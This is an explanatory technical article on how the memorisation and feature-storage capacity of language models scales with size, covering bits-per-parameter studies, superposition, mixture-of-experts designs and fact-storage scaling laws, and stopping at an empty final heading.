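# Model size and capacity per concept: how limits on memorisation and feature storage change as language models grow

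## What capacity and a concept mean in a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). It stores what it learned from its training text in its parameters, also called weights, which are a long list of numbers whose length is fixed. Training adjusts these numbers, and they don't change afterwards. A model's capacity is, loosely, how much these numbers can hold or do. Models with more than a trillion parameters now exist, but such a model does not necessarily have more room for each thing it stores than a model a thousand times smaller. It may store more things and give each of them the same amount of room, or less.

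A concept is anything a model can represent or recall as a distinct item, such as the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the riverside sense of "bank", or the topic of tax law. This definition is loose, and there is no agreed way to count concepts, which is a large part of why it is hard to say how capacity per concept changes as models grow.

### Parameters, width and depth

Almost all large language models are transformers, which are built from a stack of similar layers. For each token, the model holds a list of numbers, called the activation vector, and passes it up through the stack. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it back in. Within a layer, attention brings in information from other tokens, and the feedforward network transforms each token's vector separately. The model's width, m, is the number of entries in the vector, and its depth, L, is the number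 of layers.

A language model's weights are the same for every input, but the model computes a new activation vector for each token, which contains only information relevant to the current text. A fact about Canberra can be stored in the weights without appearing in any activation vector during a million conversations about cooking.

Width and depth together nearly fix the number of parameters, P. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the standard count. Turning one vector of m entries into another takes a matrix with m² entries, and those entries are parameters. Attention uses four such matrices, so 4m² parameters. The feedforward network expands the vector to 4m entries and then shrinks it back, which takes two matrices of 4m² each. That makes 12m² per layer, and for the whole stack

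P ≈ 12Lm²

The formula leaves out some small terms and the embedding table, which gives each vocabulary entry its starting vector. It also assumes the standard proportions just described.

The models in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), have those proportions. The smallest has 12 layers of width 768, so the formula gives 12 × 12 × 768², or about 85 million parameters. OpenAI gives a total of 125 million, because embeddings are a large share of the parameters at this size. The largest has 96 layers of width 12,288, which gives about 174 billion, close to the published 175 billion. It has 8 times as many layers as the smallest and is 16 times as wide. Because the formula squares width, it gives 8 × 16² = 2,048 times as many parameters.

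### Bits, memorising and generalising

A bit is the amount of information needed to choose between two equally likely options. A random decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits, so a random twenty-digit number carries about 66. If a model gives a text probability p, an ideal code based on that model can store the text in −log₂ p bits, so the better the model predicts a text, the fewer bits the text needs.

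That link offers a way to measure what a model has memorised. Prompting a model until it prints a passage from its training data does not prove that it memorised the passage. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a training text containing a request to calculate 2¹⁰⁰, followed by the 31-digit answer. A model that printed those digits might have stored the text, which is memorising, or done the multiplication, which is generalising. Generalising means using something learned about the process that generated the data.

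To separate the two, Morris and colleagues compare two code lengths. They take a reference model that approximates the data-generating process, and ask how many bits the text needs when only the reference model is available, and how many when the trained model is available too:

unintended memorisation of x = H(x | reference) − H(x | reference, trained model)

where H is the length of the shortest encoding. Nobody can compute the shortest encoding exactly, so they estimate it from probabilities, using whichever of the available models predicts the text better. For the twenty random digits, no reference model can beat 66 bits. If the trained model gives the right string a probability of one half, the text costs 1 bit, and the weights hold 65 bits about it. For the power of two, a reference model that is good at arithmetic already predicts the digits, so almost nothing remains to put down to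 memory.

The border between memorising and generalising therefore depends on the reference model. If the reference were bad at arithmetic, real calculation by the trained model would look like memorisation. Nobody knows the true process behind ordinary text, so Morris and colleagues used a larger model of the same family, trained on a much wider set of data, as a reasonable but imperfect substitute. Random data avoids this problem because it has no patterns to learn, so everything the model retains is memorised. Morris and colleagues define a model's capacity as the most it can memorise from any dataset, and with random data they estimate it at roughly 3.6 bits per parameter for small GPT-style models.

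### Features as directions

Within the activation vector, a concept corresponds to a feature, which is a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". "Feature" has no settled definition either. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions without committing to one, but they wrote with one in mind, that features are the properties neurons respond to in sufficiently large models. A neuron here is a single entry of a vector in a part of the network whose design makes single entries special. This definition is awkward for studying model size because it makes the number of features in a small model depend on a much larger network that may never have been trained.

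Researchers mostly agree to treat each feature as having its own direction in the m-dimensional space of activation vectors. In this picture, the vector for a given token is the sum of the directions of the active features, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is present. Word vectors are a well-known example. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near "queen", as expected if gender and royalty are separate directions. Elhage and colleagues think that both evidence and theory favour this picture, but stress that it is a substantive assumption about how networks represent things.

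A feature's direction doesn't have to line up with any single neuron. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an example with two features, each aligned with its own neuron. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features. The neurons are then polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties, whereas a monosemantic neuron responds to one. The rotation loses no information because the directions are still at right angles. A neuron that is hard to interpret therefore doesn't prove that the layer is short of room.

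Room is limited in another sense, because a space of m dimensions has at most m directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, a model represents more than m features by using directions that overlap. For example, three features can share a two-dimensional space if their directions are arrows of equal length pointing from the centre of a clock face to 12, 4 and 8. Each feature's reading is how far the activation vector extends along its arrow. If only the 12 o'clock feature is active, with strength 1, its reading is 1 and the other two readings are −½. If features can never be negative, setting negative readings to zero recovers all three values exactly. If the features at 12 and 4 are both active with strength 1, each reads ½ instead of 1, an error called interference. If all three are equally active, the arrows cancel, and the vector is the same as if none were. The scheme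 works as long as the features seldom occur together. Small networks trained on artificial data learn arrangements like this when features are rare, but Elhage and colleagues themselves call it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks.

### What the scaling law leaves out

The best-known fact about model size concerns the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text: the average of −log p over the tokens that actually came next. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes and found that, with enough data and training, the loss falls as a power of the parameter count:

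loss ≈ (8.8 × 10¹³ / P)^0.076

with P again counted without embeddings. Each doubling of P multiplies the loss by about 0.95. Eleven doublings, the distance between the two GPT-3 models, would multiply it by 0.56. In bits, the formula gives about 4.1 per token for the 85-million-parameter model and 2.3 for the one with 174 billion, although the second number stretches the fit well beyond the 1.5 billion parameters of the largest model behind it. The constant 8.8 × 10¹³ has no deeper meaning, since it depends on how one cuts text into tokens.

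The loss cannot fall to zero because text is never fully predictable, so later versions of the law add a floor: loss ≈ floor + a/P^α. The slope also differs between experimental regimes. For that reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, classes such laws as local empirical models, not universal theorems.

None of this shows what the added parameters store, because the loss is an average over every token in the test text. A larger model could lower it by recalling more rare facts, by estimating the probabilities of common words more accurately, or by carrying out a computation that the smaller model couldn't, and the curve would look the same. The loss also depends little on the model's shape. Kaplan and colleagues compared a model with 6 layers of width 4,288 to one with 48 layers of width 1,600. After a correction for the small difference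 in parameter count, the losses were within 3 percent of each other, though the first model had 2.7 times as many dimensions per layer. Width may never have been the limiting factor, or the narrower model's extra depth may have compensated for its smaller width, and the loss alone can't show which.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, compares two models with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters, trained on nearly the same amount of text (32 and 33 trillion tokens). Before any later fine-tuning, they scored 86.9 and 87.5 on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. On a verified version of SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, they scored 30.1 and 55.2. The extra size therefore appears to have gone largely into facts, although a score of 87 leaves less room for improvement than a score of 30, and the larger model is also wider, deeper and uses more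 computation per token. Even taken at face value, the scores suggest only that the larger model holds more facts, and do not measure how much room each fact gets.

### Capacity per concept is a ratio

Capacity per concept is a model's limited capacity divided by the number of concepts that share it. Larger models have more capacity, but they may also divide it among more concepts, especially since developers tend to train them on more text, which mentions more people, places and events. Capacity per concept can therefore grow, stay level or shrink as models get larger.

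Everything then depends on which resource is meant, and there are three main candidates.

- **Bits in the weights.** These limit how much the model can retain from its training data in total. A person's date of birth costs some number of bits, whether or not the date has a direction of its own anywhere in the network.
- **Dimensions in a layer.** These limit how many feature directions the layer can keep far enough apart for later layers to read them. The limit is partly a matter of precision and of how the reading works: a single number with unlimited decimal places could in principle encode every feature at once, but no ordinary layer could unpack it.
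- **Functions the weights can compute.** An activation vector can carry both "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" without any later layer working out whether both hold. Working it out takes parameters of its own.

Researchers use the word "capacity" for all of these and others. Shi and colleagues list seven quantities called capacity, and warn that it only makes sense to compare counts of the same resource.

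Capacity per concept can rise or fall as models grow, depending on whether capacity is measured in parameters or dimensions. Suppose, for illustration, that the largest GPT-3 model holds 100 times as many concepts as the smallest. It has 2,048 times the parameters, so the number of parameters per concept rises about 20-fold. Each of its layers is only 16 times as wide, so the number of dimensions per concept falls to about a sixth. The two measures conflict in this way whenever the number of concepts grows by between 16-fold and 2,048-fold. The conflict isn't specific to GPT-3, because the number of parameters grows faster than the width. It grows as the cube of the width if depth increases in proportion, and as the square if depth stays fixed.

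In recent designs, the number of parameters depends even less on the width of the activation vector. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feedforward network in a layer with many parallel ones, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes this as the main way production systems decouple capacity, meaning the total number of parameters, from the compute needed to run the model. Developers can add experts without widening the activation vector. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters and 61 layers of width 7,168. The larger of the two V4 models has the same depth and width, and most of its growth comes from having 1.5 times as many experts per layer, each with 1.5 times the inner width. Kimi K2, from another developer, also has 61 layers of width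 7,168, according to *MoRE* (2026).

| Model | Depth (L) | Width (m) | 12Lm² | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Small | 12 | 768 | 85 million | 125 million |
| GPT-3 | 96 | 12,288 | 174 billion | 175 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61 | 7,168 | 38 billion | 671 billion |
| Kimi K2 | 61 | 7,168 | 38 billion | 1.04 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61 | 7,168 | 38 billion | 1.6 trillion |

For the last three models, the formula is off by a factor of 18 to 43, and all three are narrower than GPT-3 was in 2020. Width has also become ambiguous. V4 uses hyper-connections, which carry four vectors between layers and mix them into one at the entrance to each layer. Each layer still takes 7,168 numbers as input, but the stream connecting the layers holds 28,672, so the number of dimensions per concept in this model depends on which width is used.

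## How many bits each parameter can hold

Bits in the weights have a clear upper limit, because the limit follows from counting. If each of P parameters takes b bits to write down, the weights have 2^(bP) possible settings. Now take K independent facts, each of which could have had any of V values. There are V^K possible sets of such facts, and a network that can learn any of these sets needs a separate setting for each one. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), a paper on how feedforward networks store facts, gives the resulting bound:

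bP ≥ K log₂ V

With 16-bit parameters, which are common in training, no architecture can store more than 16 bits of independent facts per parameter. Three sets of experiments found that trained models store much less, about 3.6, 2 and 0.8 bits per parameter. These estimates probably differ more because of how the researchers trained the models and what they counted than because of the models themselves.

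### Filling a model with random data

The highest figure comes from the random-data experiments of Morris and colleagues, who drew every token from a vocabulary of 2,048. A random choice among 2,048 options is worth 11 bits, so a sequence of 64 tokens holds 704 bits. Since there is nothing to generalise from, the amount memorised is a simple difference:

memorised bits = 704 × number of sequences − code length of those sequences under the trained model

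GPT-2-style models with 1 to 8 layers and between 100,000 and 20 million parameters were trained from scratch on datasets of increasing size. The models memorised small datasets completely, but past a certain dataset size, the total amount they memorised stopped rising.

In one series of runs, Morris and colleagues trained a 2-layer model with roughly 670,000 parameters on 4,096 random sequences and varied the sequence length between runs. At 16 tokens per sequence, the dataset held 721,000 bits, and the model memorised 715,000 of them. At 64 tokens, the dataset held 2.9 million bits, and the model memorised 2.3 million. At 256 tokens, the dataset held 11.5 million bits, but memorisation had plateaued at 2.4 million.

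The highest total that Morris and colleagues measured for each model rises roughly linearly with parameter count, by 3.64 bits per parameter. The version of the paper at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, is retitled *How much can language models memorize?* and also gives a figure of about 3.6. Their table of 16 width and depth combinations, from 80,000 to 6.9 million parameters, gives an average of 3.5 and a range from 2.9 to 3.9, with no steady trend by size. Capacity per parameter falls with width in single-layer models but rises with width in 8-layer models. All these values are lower limits, since training may not find the best possible weights.

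One figure in the paper misleadingly labels the capacity of a model with 6.86 million parameters as "23.9 MB", which reads as megabytes. The table lists the same model at 25.1 million bits, which is 3.65 bits per parameter, or 3.1 megabytes in total. A capacity of 23.9 megabytes would mean about 28 bits per parameter, but each parameter has only 16 bits. The number is right if the unit is the mebibit (2²⁰ bits), since 25.1 million bits equal 23.9 mebibits.

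The same model can store 25.1 million bits, enough for about 36,000 random sequences of 704 bits each. Morris and colleagues report that when the dataset grows beyond capacity, the total number of bits stored stays constant and the model divides them equally among the sequences. With 72,000 sequences, it would hold about half of each one. A model with twice the parameters could hold all of them in full. A model four times the original size would store no more of each sequence than the doubled model, because each has only 704 bits, so the additional capacity could only go to other sequences.

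### Real text once the model is full

A model can lower its loss on ordinary text without storing particular passages. Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with 64-token sequences from FineWeb, a public collection of web text, after removing duplicates. Unintended memorisation at first rises with the size of the dataset, as it does for random data. Once the dataset exceeds the model's capacity, unintended memorisation falls, as the model replaces details of individual passages with patterns that hold across many.

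The turning point also shows up in the loss on text outside the training set, which gets worse as the size of the dataset (in bits) approaches the model's capacity and improves quickly once the dataset exceeds it. This pattern is known as double descent. One theory from Morris and colleagues is that a model with no room left to store passages separately has to share information between them, and that this sharing leads to generalisation.

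Memorisation was measured against a stronger reference model, so the count excludes whatever the smaller model has learned about grammar or common phrases. The fall in memorisation therefore does not mean that the weights hold less information.

With real text, unlike random data, the model also divides its memory unevenly among passages. In a 20-million-parameter model trained past its capacity on mostly English text, the passages with the rarest words were typically the most memorised. Seventeen of the top twenty contained tokens from other languages, such as Japanese, Chinese and Hebrew. The model could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from a single token. Presumably English patterns did little to help predict these passages, so the model could lower its loss on them only by storing them.

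Morris and colleagues also tested extraction by giving a model the first 32 tokens of a sequence and checking whether it completed the rest exactly. Models trained on very small datasets completed every training sequence. As the training set grew, the completion rate fell and levelled off above zero, at almost exactly the rate for sequences the model had never seen. So on a large dataset without duplicates, all the successful completions came from generalising.

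A more sensitive test is membership inference, which uses a model's loss on a text to guess whether the text was in its training data. Morris and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts the success of this test from the ratio of dataset size to capacity, then tested the curve on two larger models, with 124 million and 1.56 billion parameters. It predicted a score of 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing, for the smaller model trained on 13.6 million sequences and the larger one trained on 171 million. The observed scores were 0.53 and 0.55. For a predicted score of 0.75, they were 0.66 and 0.71. The capacity measurements stop at about 20 million parameters, so this is their only evidence on larger models, and it is indirect. It suggests that capacity keeps growing roughly in proportion to parameter count, since the two dataset sizes were calculated on that assumption.

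### Counting facts in invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a model can learn from readable English and store. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. A program wrote a short biography of each person, choosing at random among 50 sentence templates for each attribute. The biography also mentioned the city where the person worked, which added no information because the employer determined it.

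Because every attribute is a random choice from a known list, its information content is easy to work out. There are 67,200 possible birth dates, worth 16.0 bits. The birth city is worth 7.6 bits, the university 8.2, the field of study 6.6 and the employer 8.0, and a random pronoun adds 1 bit. The total is 47.6 bits per person. Names also count, since the model has to learn which of 160 million possible names are in the data, and picking one of those takes 27.3 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li subtract whatever the model still needs to be told:

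bits stored per person = (27.3 − bits to encode the name) + (47.6 − bits to encode the attributes)

As in the random-data experiments, the code lengths come from the model's probabilities, but they cover only the words that carry facts, not phrases such as "was born on". If a model gives the correct set of attributes a probability of one half, encoding them still takes 1 bit, so the model is credited with 46.6 of the 47.6 bits. Even a perfect model can't predict whose biography comes next. With a million people, singling out a name takes 19.9 bits, so a perfect model is credited with 7.3 bits per name and about 55 bits per person in total. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that, apart from small terms, the weights must contain at least as many bits as the total credited across all people.

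"Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3" trained GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters, showing them each fact 1,000 times, usually in different wording. The best models stored slightly more than 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Models with at least one parameter for every 1.8 bits of data learned nearly everything, whatever their width and depth, although single-layer models did slightly worse. Storing the facts about a million people, which contain 55 million bits, would therefore take a model with about 30 million parameters.

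The models could also use the facts they had stored. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, they could answer questions about the other half almost as well as they could complete the original biographies. Only models at their capacity limit lost noticeable accuracy, by a factor of 1.2. There is less evidence at the top of the size range. For datasets of 2 million people or more, Allen-Zhu and Li ran the full 1,000 exposures with just one model size per dataset, because the runs took so much computing time. The run with 10 million people used 64 graphics processors for 8.5 days.

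### Exposure and low-quality data

When each fact appeared only 100 times during training, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter instead of 2. A model therefore has a smaller effective capacity for facts that are rare in its training text.

The difference in capacity between architectures also depends on exposure. Allen-Zhu and Li found that removing the feedforward networks did not lower capacity per parameter at 1,000 exposures, which means that attention layers can also store facts. At 100 exposures, removing them lowered capacity by a factor of more than 1.5. Models in the style of LLaMA and Mistral, two families of openly released models, fell short of GPT-2 by a factor of 1.3 at 100 exposures but matched it at 1,000. Allen-Zhu and Li traced the shortfall to these models' more elaborate feedforward networks, which are harder to train, so the models need more exposures to reach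 the same capacity.

Low-quality data have a much larger effect. In one experiment, an eighth of the training tokens came from the useful biographies and the rest from biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn about them. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the model stored a twentieth as many useful bits per parameter as it did without the junk. Longer training made up most of the loss. Compared with 100 exposures on clean data, the model stored fewer useful bits per parameter by a factor of 3 at 300 exposures and 1.3 at 1,000.

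The junk seems to have slowed down the learning of everything else. Allen-Zhu and Li describe the effect as a reduction in capacity, but the junk can't have been filling the weights, since the models learned almost none of it. Two variations support the slower-learning explanation. The junk did no harm when it consisted of the same 1,000 people repeated. The factor of 20 shrank to 2 when every useful biography began with a special marker, presumably because the model could learn which text was worth storing. A web address at the start of each document might have the same effect in real training data.

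The wording of the training data can also affect how much a model stores. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rewriting the same biography many times does not reduce capacity and sometimes helps. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) reports a less favourable result for a 35-million-parameter model trained on facts about 15,000 invented people, presented both as biographies and as question-and-answer pairs. The model answered nearly all the questions correctly but was less accurate on the biographies, and the paper concludes that the two formats were competing for capacity. If so, a model can use bits twice to store the same fact, and counting only distinct facts will underestimate how much of its capacity is in use.

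### Numerical precision

Storing parameters at higher precision adds little capacity in practice, even though the counting bound is proportional to the number of bits in each parameter. When Morris and colleagues repeated their runs with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, average capacity rose only 9 percent, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the parameters of their trained 16-bit models to 8 bits, a step called quantisation, with no noticeable loss even in models that were full. A model can thus store 2 bits in each 8-bit parameter, a quarter of the theoretical maximum. Rounding to 4 bits cut capacity to about 0.7 bits per parameter. Parameters with 4 bits might still be able to hold 2 bits each, since Allen-Zhu and Li used only one software package, which rounds a model after training. They suggest that rounding during training may be necessary for good 4-bit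 models.

*Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) finds that small released models, after much harsher quantisation, still write rare words that they can no longer define. The study's two mixture-of-experts models degraded less than their active size would suggest, which the paper explains by arguing that their larger total number of parameters protects their stored knowledge. The paper notes that this is an inference, because Allen-Zhu and Li never quantised a mixture-of-experts model.

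### Experts and lookup tables

In a mixture-of-experts model, most parameters are unused for any given token, so they may not count towards capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by replacing each feedforward network with 32 small experts and sending each token to one of them. For a layer of width m, the experts have 64m² parameters and attention has 4m². Each token uses 2m² of the expert parameters and all of the attention parameters, or 6m² out of 68m² (8.8 percent).

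With a mixture-of-experts design, capacity per parameter fell by a factor of 1.3 at 1,000 exposures, to about 1.5 bits, and by a factor of 1.5 at 100 exposures. It would have fallen about 11-fold if only the parameters active for each token mattered. Counting only those active parameters would raise the 1.5 bits to 17 bits per parameter, more than a 16-bit number can hold. The experts that are idle for one token must therefore also store facts, which other tokens retrieve.

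More recent work supports this result, though it doesn't measure bits. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained families of mixture-of-experts models under fixed compute budgets. Performance on memorisation tasks improved with total parameters, whereas reasoning depended on the computation per token and on enough training text per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates the size of released models from the facts they can recall, and finds that recall in mixture-of-experts models follows the total parameter count more closely than the active one. If capacity does depend on total parameters, a model such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which grew mainly by adding and enlarging experts, can store many more bits as a result. This is uncertain because the experiment that counted bits used only 32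 experts per layer, and current models have hundreds.

Lookup memories separate storage from computation even further. The best-known recent design is Engram, which DeepSeek introduced in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026). An Engram layer converts the last few tokens into row numbers of a large table and reads the vectors stored there. It then scales what it adds to the activation vector by a gate, a number computed from those vectors and the current context. Enlarging the table adds parameters but almost no computation. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), the gate tends to be high for multi-word names and fixed phrases, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has two Engram layers.

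There doesn't seem to be a figure in bits per parameter for these tables yet, but one test shows that a larger table isn't always better. *User as Engram* (2026) tests five table sizes with three amounts of training text and two sizes of surrounding network. With the most text, the best table had 51.2 million parameters in both networks. Smaller tables could not address enough distinct facts, and in the largest one each slot got too little training. With less text, smaller tables did better. As with the biographies, a parameter holds its share of facts only if it is trained often enough.

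### Why the constants differ

The lowest of the three figures comes from *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026), a study of grokking, in which a network fits its training examples long before it does well on new ones. The study adapted the random-data method to transformers with 5,600 to 20,700 parameters. Each example consisted of four random tokens and a random label, and only the label counted toward capacity. Capacity rose almost linearly with the number of parameters, at 0.785 bits per parameter, or 0.830 if the fitted line has to pass through zero.

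| Study | Parameters | What the model learns | Exposures | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 100,000 to 20 million | Random sequences | About 57,000 at capacity | 3.6 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | 1 to 500 million | Biographies | 1,000 | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | 1 to 500 million | Biographies | 100 | 1 |
| Song and Ye | 5,600 to 20,700 | Random labels | Up to 5,000 | 0.8 |

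Training length is one likely reason for the differences. Morris and colleagues trained each model for a million steps with 2,048 sequences per step, about 2 billion sequences in all. For the 6.86-million-parameter model, whose capacity is 36,000 sequences, that comes to some 57,000 exposures of each. When the dataset had 8 million sequences, each came up only about 250 times, and the total at the end of training was little more than half of the plateau. (The paper's absolute figures for these runs don't match its own table, so only the ratio is usable.)

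Song and Ye measured directly how long memorising takes. The number of passes through the data that a model needs to reach 99 percent accuracy on random labels depends almost entirely on f, the size of the dataset as a fraction of the model's capacity:

passes ≈ 12 × e^(11.1 f)

Memorising a dataset that fills a tenth of the model's capacity takes about 37 passes, and one that fills half takes about 3,100. The formula covers fractions only up to 0.51, but the trend explains why a tenfold increase in exposure adds so little storage. A larger model also memorises the same data in fewer passes, because the data fills a smaller fraction of its capacity.

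Allen-Zhu and Li doubt that training beyond 1,000 exposures would raise capacity much above 2 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues reached 3.6 bits after much longer training, which makes this less certain, although their data were also different. Quantisation can't explain the gap, because the figure of 2 bits comes from unquantised models, and rounding their parameters to 8 bits didn't change it. Morris and colleagues wrongly describe that figure as an estimate obtained through quantisation.

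Song and Ye's training settings probably explain much of why their figure is low. They used strong weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Both make memorising harder. Allen-Zhu and Li used far weaker weight decay and no dropout. Song and Ye also stopped a run after 100 passes without an improvement in its loss. They describe their result as the storage achieved under these settings, not as the most the architecture can hold.

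The studies also count bits differently. Each token in the random sequences can add 11 bits to the measured total, whereas in Song and Ye's data only the label counts, even though the model must also tell the inputs apart. Parameter counts differ too. Allen-Zhu and Li leave out the embeddings of tokens that never occur in the biographies, so a GPT-2 model that others list at 124 million parameters counts as 88 million. With the full count, its 2 bits per parameter would be about 1.4. None of the three studies changed these factors one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

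In all the studies, doubling the parameters within a given set-up about doubles the number of bits the model can hold. *MeMo* (2025), which builds a language model out of simple associative memories, finds the same for a single memory, however its parameters are arranged. Linear growth makes sense for independent random facts. Learning one tells the model nothing about another, so each fact takes up its full number of bits, and at fixed precision the total available grows in proportion to P. But that total is only an upper limit, and trained models use a quarter of it or less, so storage could still grow faster than P over some range of sizes. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) claims that it does for random facts. The largest models in the three capacity studies are also thousands of times smaller than today's largest.

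### Capacity per training token

If capacity is c bits per parameter and the model trains on D tokens, each token's share is

capacity per token = cP / D

A common rule of thumb for using a training budget efficiently is 20 tokens per parameter, so D = 20P. With c = 3.6 bits per parameter, a model then has 3.6 / 20 = 0.18 bits of capacity per training token, whether it has 100 million parameters or 100 billion. This share rises with model size only if the training data grow more slowly than the parameter count.

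The ratio of capacity to training data varies between models. OpenAI trained all its GPT-3 models on the same 300 billion tokens, so the largest had 1,400 times as much capacity per token as the smallest. Morris and colleagues mention Meta's Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 that was trained on 15 trillion tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Bits per token at c = 3.6 |
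|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Small | 125 million | 300 billion | 2,400 | 0.0015 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 0.0019 |
| DeepSeek-V4, smaller model | 284 billion | 32 trillion | 113 | 0.032 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 21 | 0.17 |

The comparison between rows is more reliable than the individual values. The constant comes from small models without mixture-of-experts layers, trained on random data for tens of thousands of exposures. Experiments on mixture-of-experts models suggest a somewhat lower constant for the two DeepSeek models. The constant should be lower still for facts that appear only a few times in the training text.

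Low values in the last column also explain why membership inference fails on most large models. Morris and colleagues predict that with 100 or more tokens per parameter, an attacker using only the loss can do no better than guess for an average passage. By the same law, an attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 21 tokens per parameter, should do little better than guessing, because the attack scored only 0.55 on the larger of their two test models, which had about 7 tokens per parameter.

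Capacity per token is different from capacity per concept, though, and most tokens are largely predictable from patterns the model has already learned. A random birth date takes 16 bits to store in a model of any size. A model with 0.18 bits of capacity per training token therefore has room for one such date per 89 tokens, and Llama 3 8B has room for one per 8,000 or so. Whether either model runs short depends on the number of distinct facts in the text, which probably grows more slowly than the number of tokens because additional text often repeats facts. In that case, among models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, larger ones would have more bits for each distinct fact, and each fact would also appear more often in their training text.

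## Whether fact storage can grow faster than the parameter count

Two studies of facts written as triples, such as (Paris, capital of, France), report growth laws that look incompatible. In the first, the number of facts a model can memorise rises in proportion to its parameter count. In the second, it rises exponentially with the model's width, although the parameters in a layer grow only with the square of the width. If the second law counted all of a model's parameters, a large enough model would need almost no parameters per fact. The counting bound rules that out at fixed precision, so the facts must be stored in parameters that the second law does not count.

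### Linear growth on real facts

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, trained models with the architecture of Qwen, an openly released model family, on a commercial table of 10 million companies. The table had fields such as founding date and legal representative. Given a company and a field, a model had to produce the exact value. A model's capacity was the largest number of facts it could be trained on while still recalling 95 percent of them.

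Capacity rose linearly with size among models with 30 million to 0.5 billion parameters trained for the same number of passes through the data. A line fitted to models with at most 38 million parameters outside the embeddings also predicted the capacity of one with 308 million. Capacity rose quickly with more passes at first, then levelled off at about 1,000 passes. With fewer than about 35 passes, the models memorised almost nothing accurately.

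The number of facts a model could store also grew linearly with its size on Wikidata, a public database of facts. Lu and colleagues extrapolated from this trend to all of Wikidata's roughly 15 billion triples. They estimated that memorising them in 100 training passes would take a model with 1,000 billion parameters outside the embeddings, or about 67 per triple. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has more parameters than that in total, but most of these triples probably don't appear 100 times in ordinary training text. The estimate also extrapolates far beyond the sizes of the models tested.

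### Logarithmic growth in width

In October 2026, Basareh and colleagues objected that Lu and colleagues measured their scaling law at 50 to 200 passes and only partly tuned the training, so the models may not have reached their limit. Basareh and colleagues look for that limit using random facts. Each dataset has n entities and three relations. For each pair of an entity and a relation, a program picks the object at random from the same n entities, which gives N = 3n facts. The 11 datasets range from 45 to 49,920 facts.

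The models follow GPT-2 but have one layer and one attention head. Every entity and every relation has its own token. The model reads two tokens, the subject and the relation, and has to rank the right object first. It passes only if it gets every fact right for 50 training steps in a row. Training lasts at most 40,000 steps after warm-up, and each step uses the whole dataset, so each fact gets up to 40,000 exposures in that period.

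For each dataset, the search starts at width 32, halves the width until training fails, and then narrows down the smallest width that works. An automatic procedure tunes the learning rate, the weight decay and the shape of the learning-rate schedule, with 60 trials for each of two types of schedule and three random seeds per trial.

The smallest successful width, averaged over seeds, rose from 3.3 for 45 facts to 19 for 49,920. The best-fitting curve is

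m ≈ 2.76 × ln(N + 80.6) − 10.1

On this curve, doubling a large dataset adds about 1.9 dimensions, however large it already is.

Basareh and colleagues compared this curve with others using a lack-of-fit test, which checks whether a curve misses the average results by more than the variation between seeds can explain. A p-value below 0.05 counts against the curve. The logarithm with an offset passed (p = 0.67). A straight line failed, and so did a power law, m ≈ 1.38 × N^0.26 (p = 0.00003). The power law passed when the data only went up to 6,240 facts, so the evidence against it comes from the largest datasets. A second search, for the largest dataset that each width can hold, also favoured the logarithm, but less clearly (p = 0.085).

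The choice between these two curves matters little for the dispute with Lu and colleagues. The layer has about 12m² parameters, so even under the power law its parameter count would grow only as N^0.52, far more slowly than the number of facts.

Tuning made a large difference. When Basareh and colleagues searched only over the learning rate and batch size, the required width grew roughly as N^0.75, so the layer's parameter count grew as N^1.5. Random batches also made the models' capacity look smaller than it was, because an unlucky batch could set training back by many steps. Basareh and colleagues conclude that their results differ from earlier ones because of training methods.

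### Counting the bits

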